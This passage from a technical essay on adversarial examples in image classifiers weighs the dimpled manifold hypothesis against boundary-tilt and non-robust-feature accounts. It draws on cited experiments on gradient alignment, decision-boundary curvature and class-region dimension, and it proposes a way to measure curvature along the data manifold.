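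They also followed the gradient during training on the digits. Its on-manifold part started at chance level, rose quickly in the first steps and then declined as the network fitted the labels. Adversarial training prevented the decline. The dimpled manifold account suggests instead that the boundary first settles parallel to the manifold, and the on-manifold part then grows as the dimples form.

Kim and colleagues interpret the aligned gradients as a sign that adversarial training removes boundary tilt. In the earlier tilting example, with the score x₁ + t · x₂, an attack of length ε lowers the score of a correctly classified example by ε · √(1 + t²), so adversarial training favours a smaller t. The on-manifold share of the gradient is 1/(1 + t²), which rises from 1 to 50 per cent as t falls from 10 to 1. In Kim and colleagues' experiment with two elongated clusters of points in a plane,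 stronger training attacks removed more of the tilt.

The features account also predicts aligned gradients. Under Goh's formula, non-robust linear features lie along directions where the data vary little, so a network that stops using them is left with directions where the data vary more.

A theorem by Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explains why all three accounts agree. A small random change u alters the score by g · u, where g is the gradient. If u is equally likely to point in any direction, the average squared effect of its off-manifold part, divided by that of the whole change, is

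‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖².

A model's gradient therefore lies mostly along the manifold exactly when the model is relatively insensitive to small off-manifold noise. Any account in which robust training mainly removes off-manifold sensitivity predicts aligned gradients. Aligned gradients are also to be expected more generally, because reducing the on-manifold part of the gradient raises the training loss, while reducing the off-manifold part need not.

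Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three robust training methods. As they strengthened each method, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell while sensitivity to on-manifold noise stayed about the same. Beyond a certain strength, on-manifold sensitivity fell too, and accuracy dropped steeply. Shamir and colleagues predict the first stage, but removing a tilt would have the same effect, because in the tilting example the distance to the boundary along the data is 1 for every t.

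Bell's experiment with projected MNIST digits showed that aligning the gradient is not enough to make a network robust. In the same kind of experiment, *On The Relationship Between Data Manifolds and Adversarial Examples* (Geyer, Bell and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarial training with the penalty on off-manifold gradients. The penalty aligned the gradients slightly better but left the networks much easier to fool with PGD.

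Shortening the gradient helps much more. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) trained a network without adversarial examples, instead penalising the size of the loss gradient on ImageNet photographs. The network classified 51.6 per cent of images correctly when an attacker could change each colour value by up to 4/255, compared with 56.1 per cent after adversarial training and none after conventional training. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 84.2 to 77.8 per cent.

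This fits Shamir and colleagues' claim that limiting the gradient reduces accuracy and deepens the dimples. But a smaller gradient can move any boundary farther away, whether it is dimpled, tilted or neither. The gradient's direction also has some effect. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues obtained substantial robustness by training gradients to concentrate on image edges, with no explicit penalty on their size.

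### The boundary around 100 photographs

The gradients cannot distinguish between the accounts, so the shape of the boundary matters more. Paiton and colleagues ran their search for successive perpendicular paths to the boundary in 50 directions around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They compared a conventionally trained ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially with a budget of 0.5.

The table shows how many of the 100 images each network still classified correctly after perturbations of different lengths. The counts are converted from the reported accuracies.

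| Length | Conventional, first direction | Conventional, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 54 | 88 | 95 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 11 | 88 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 72 | 96 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 81 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 19 |

The median distance in the first direction was between 0.1 and 0.25 for the conventional network and between 0.5 and 1 for the adversarially trained one. In both networks, the distance increased slowly from one direction to the next.

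The greater distance is consistent with deeper dimples, but they may still be too shallow to turn the shortest perturbation along the manifold. For clusters spaced L apart, the threshold depth is L/π. Risse and colleagues' distances between CIFAR-10 images of different classes give thresholds between 1.1 and 5.9. Most of the measured distances to the decision boundary are below that range, so in the cosine model the shortest perturbations should remain mostly off-manifold after adversarial training with this budget. A large on-manifold part would need another explanation, unless clusters of different classes are closer together than the images in the collection suggest.

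### Flatter boundaries

The boundary has 3,071 principal curvatures at each point, one for each of 3,071 perpendicular directions within it. A curvature of 1/r means the boundary bends like a circle of radius r in that direction. Paiton and colleagues calculated these curvatures at ten boundary points around each of 50 images, using networks with smooth neurons so that the second derivatives exist. At every point, the boundary bent toward one side in some directions and toward the other side in others. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. A smaller test with a larger network gave largely consistent results.

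Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples fill large, continuous regions. They reject Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples are isolated, and a 2019 proposal by Yu and colleagues that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause them. They leave for future work the connections with non-robust features and with overfitting, which Tanay and Griffin emphasised. They do not discuss the dimpled manifold.

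The flattening seems to contradict the prediction of deeper dimples. If adversarial training makes dimples five times as deep without changing their spacing, their bottoms should be five times as curved.

Defenders of the account can reply that Paiton and colleagues did not separate on-manifold from off-manifold curvature. A dimple has to curve only in the on-manifold directions. If k is 26, they make up less than 1 per cent of the 3,071 directions, so flattening in the rest could hide an increase in curvature in these few. Paiton and colleagues did measure curvature within random subspaces and within the subspaces that their attack directions span, but neither is the tangent plane. However, this reply implies that a conventional boundary curves considerably off the manifold, which the drawing of a dimpled sheet does not include or explain.

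The distance from an image to the boundary also limits how sharply the boundary can curve around the image. At the nearest point, the radius of curvature cannot be smaller than this distance, or another boundary point would be nearer. The curvature around the image can therefore be at most 10 at a distance of 0.1 and 4 at 0.25, but only 2 at 0.5 and 1 at 1. Some flattening at the nearest points may follow from the greater distance alone. The cosine dimple reaches the limit at a depth of exactly 1/π, where the nearest point stops being straight down.

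It is also unclear which sign convention Paiton and colleagues use for curvature. They describe the negative average curvature of conventional networks as the boundary bowing outward, which suggests the bowl shape of a dimple. But they also state that the nearest boundary point can have positive curvature only if the radius of curvature exceeds the point's distance from the image, which applies to a boundary that wraps around the image. If positive curvature means wrapping, the conventional boundary bulges towards the image on average, the reverse of a dimple. The negative average is not evidence for dimples until the convention is clear.

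Paiton and colleagues also recorded which classes lay across the boundary. After adversarial training, the mix of nearby classes became more even for eight of the ten original classes, and for six of the ten in the larger network. If training only deepened the dimples, the neighbouring classes should stay much the same. The change is weak evidence against the prediction, because the search reaches further from the image in a robust network and may meet other classes there.

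### Class regions that fill the input space

Salvatore and colleagues attribute the closeness of the boundary to the size of the class regions rather than to a sheet. A class region is the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class with more than 90 per cent confidence.

To sample a region, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 90 per cent. They measured the spread of the samples with the participation ratio,

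(λ₁ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + … + λₙ²),

where the λs are the variances along the samples' principal components. The ratio is n if the samples vary equally in all n directions and 1 if they vary in only one. This is the source of their figure of about 3,060 dimensions for a conventional CIFAR-10 network. For real photographs of one class, the ratio was about 10. Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had lower ratios, down to about 250, and their class regions were further from random noise.

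They support the argument with a simplified model of a class region as a filled ellipsoid. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises to 3,072, the typical distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 22 to about 7. This trend fits the argument, but 7 is still dozens of times the distance at which attacks on conventional networks succeed.

There are serious objections to the dimension estimates. If a continuous network classifies an input with more than 90 per cent confidence, a small enough change to the input leaves the confidence above 90 per cent. Every non-empty class region therefore has the full 3,072 dimensions in the strict sense, however robust the network is. The participation ratio measures only how widely the samples spread, which depends on where the search starts. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its ratio is high. If a region is close to every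 starting point, the samples are only slightly altered noise and have a similarly high ratio. The high ratio may therefore be a result of the closeness rather than its cause.

One critic repeated the search from images of a single uniform colour and got about 3 dimensions with the participation ratio and about 13 with the neighbour-based estimator. The critic also added noise to pictures while keeping them recognisable to people, and got about 250 dimensions for human categories, similar to the participation ratio of the most robust networks. Robust networks are usually only 60 to 70 per cent confident about photographs they classify correctly, so the 90 per cent threshold selects unusually extreme inputs for them. This could account for some of the fall in the ratio.

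A ratio of 3,060 is compatible with a dimpled sheet, since the regions above and below the sheet also have full dimension. The two explanations differ on whether the boundary is close to photographs in particular, because it clings to them, or to every input, because the regions fill the input space. Salvatore and colleagues compared the distance to the "truck" region from photographs of other classes with the distance from random noise. Across networks, the two distances were strongly correlated, and photographs were only slightly closer. This suggests that most of the closeness is unrelated to the data manifold, although they measured the distance to a confident region of one chosen class, not to the nearest boundary.

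Their samples from robust networks also count against the claim that adversarial training changes little besides the dimples. Deepening the dimples would not change the boundary far from the manifold, so a search that starts from noise should still end in noise. But in the most robust networks, some searches ended in recognisable horses, dogs and deer. Adversarial training must therefore have changed how these networks classify inputs far from any photograph.

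### Measuring curvature along the manifold

Researchers could decide whether adversarial training deepens the dimples by measuring the boundary's curvature only in the on-manifold directions. Paiton and colleagues provide a formula for the curvature within any chosen subspace, so researchers could apply it to the manifold's tangent plane. They would need images with a known manifold, such as those of Koulakis and Seibold, and pairs of networks with the same starting weights, one trained conventionally and the other adversarially.

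For each image, they would find the boundary in an off-manifold direction, record its distance d and calculate its curvature in the tangent directions. They would then subtract the curvature of the data manifold itself, since a boundary that follows a curved surface bends even without dimples. For a cosine dimple with spacing L, the remaining curvature is

π² · d / L²,

and the boundary wraps around the image. Since L depends only on the data, the curvature should rise in proportion to d after adversarial training. A flat, tilted boundary would have no curvature of its own at any distance. If the on-manifold curvature fell while d grew, the dimples would not have deepened in the way Shamir and colleagues describe, regardless of what happened in the off-manifold directions.
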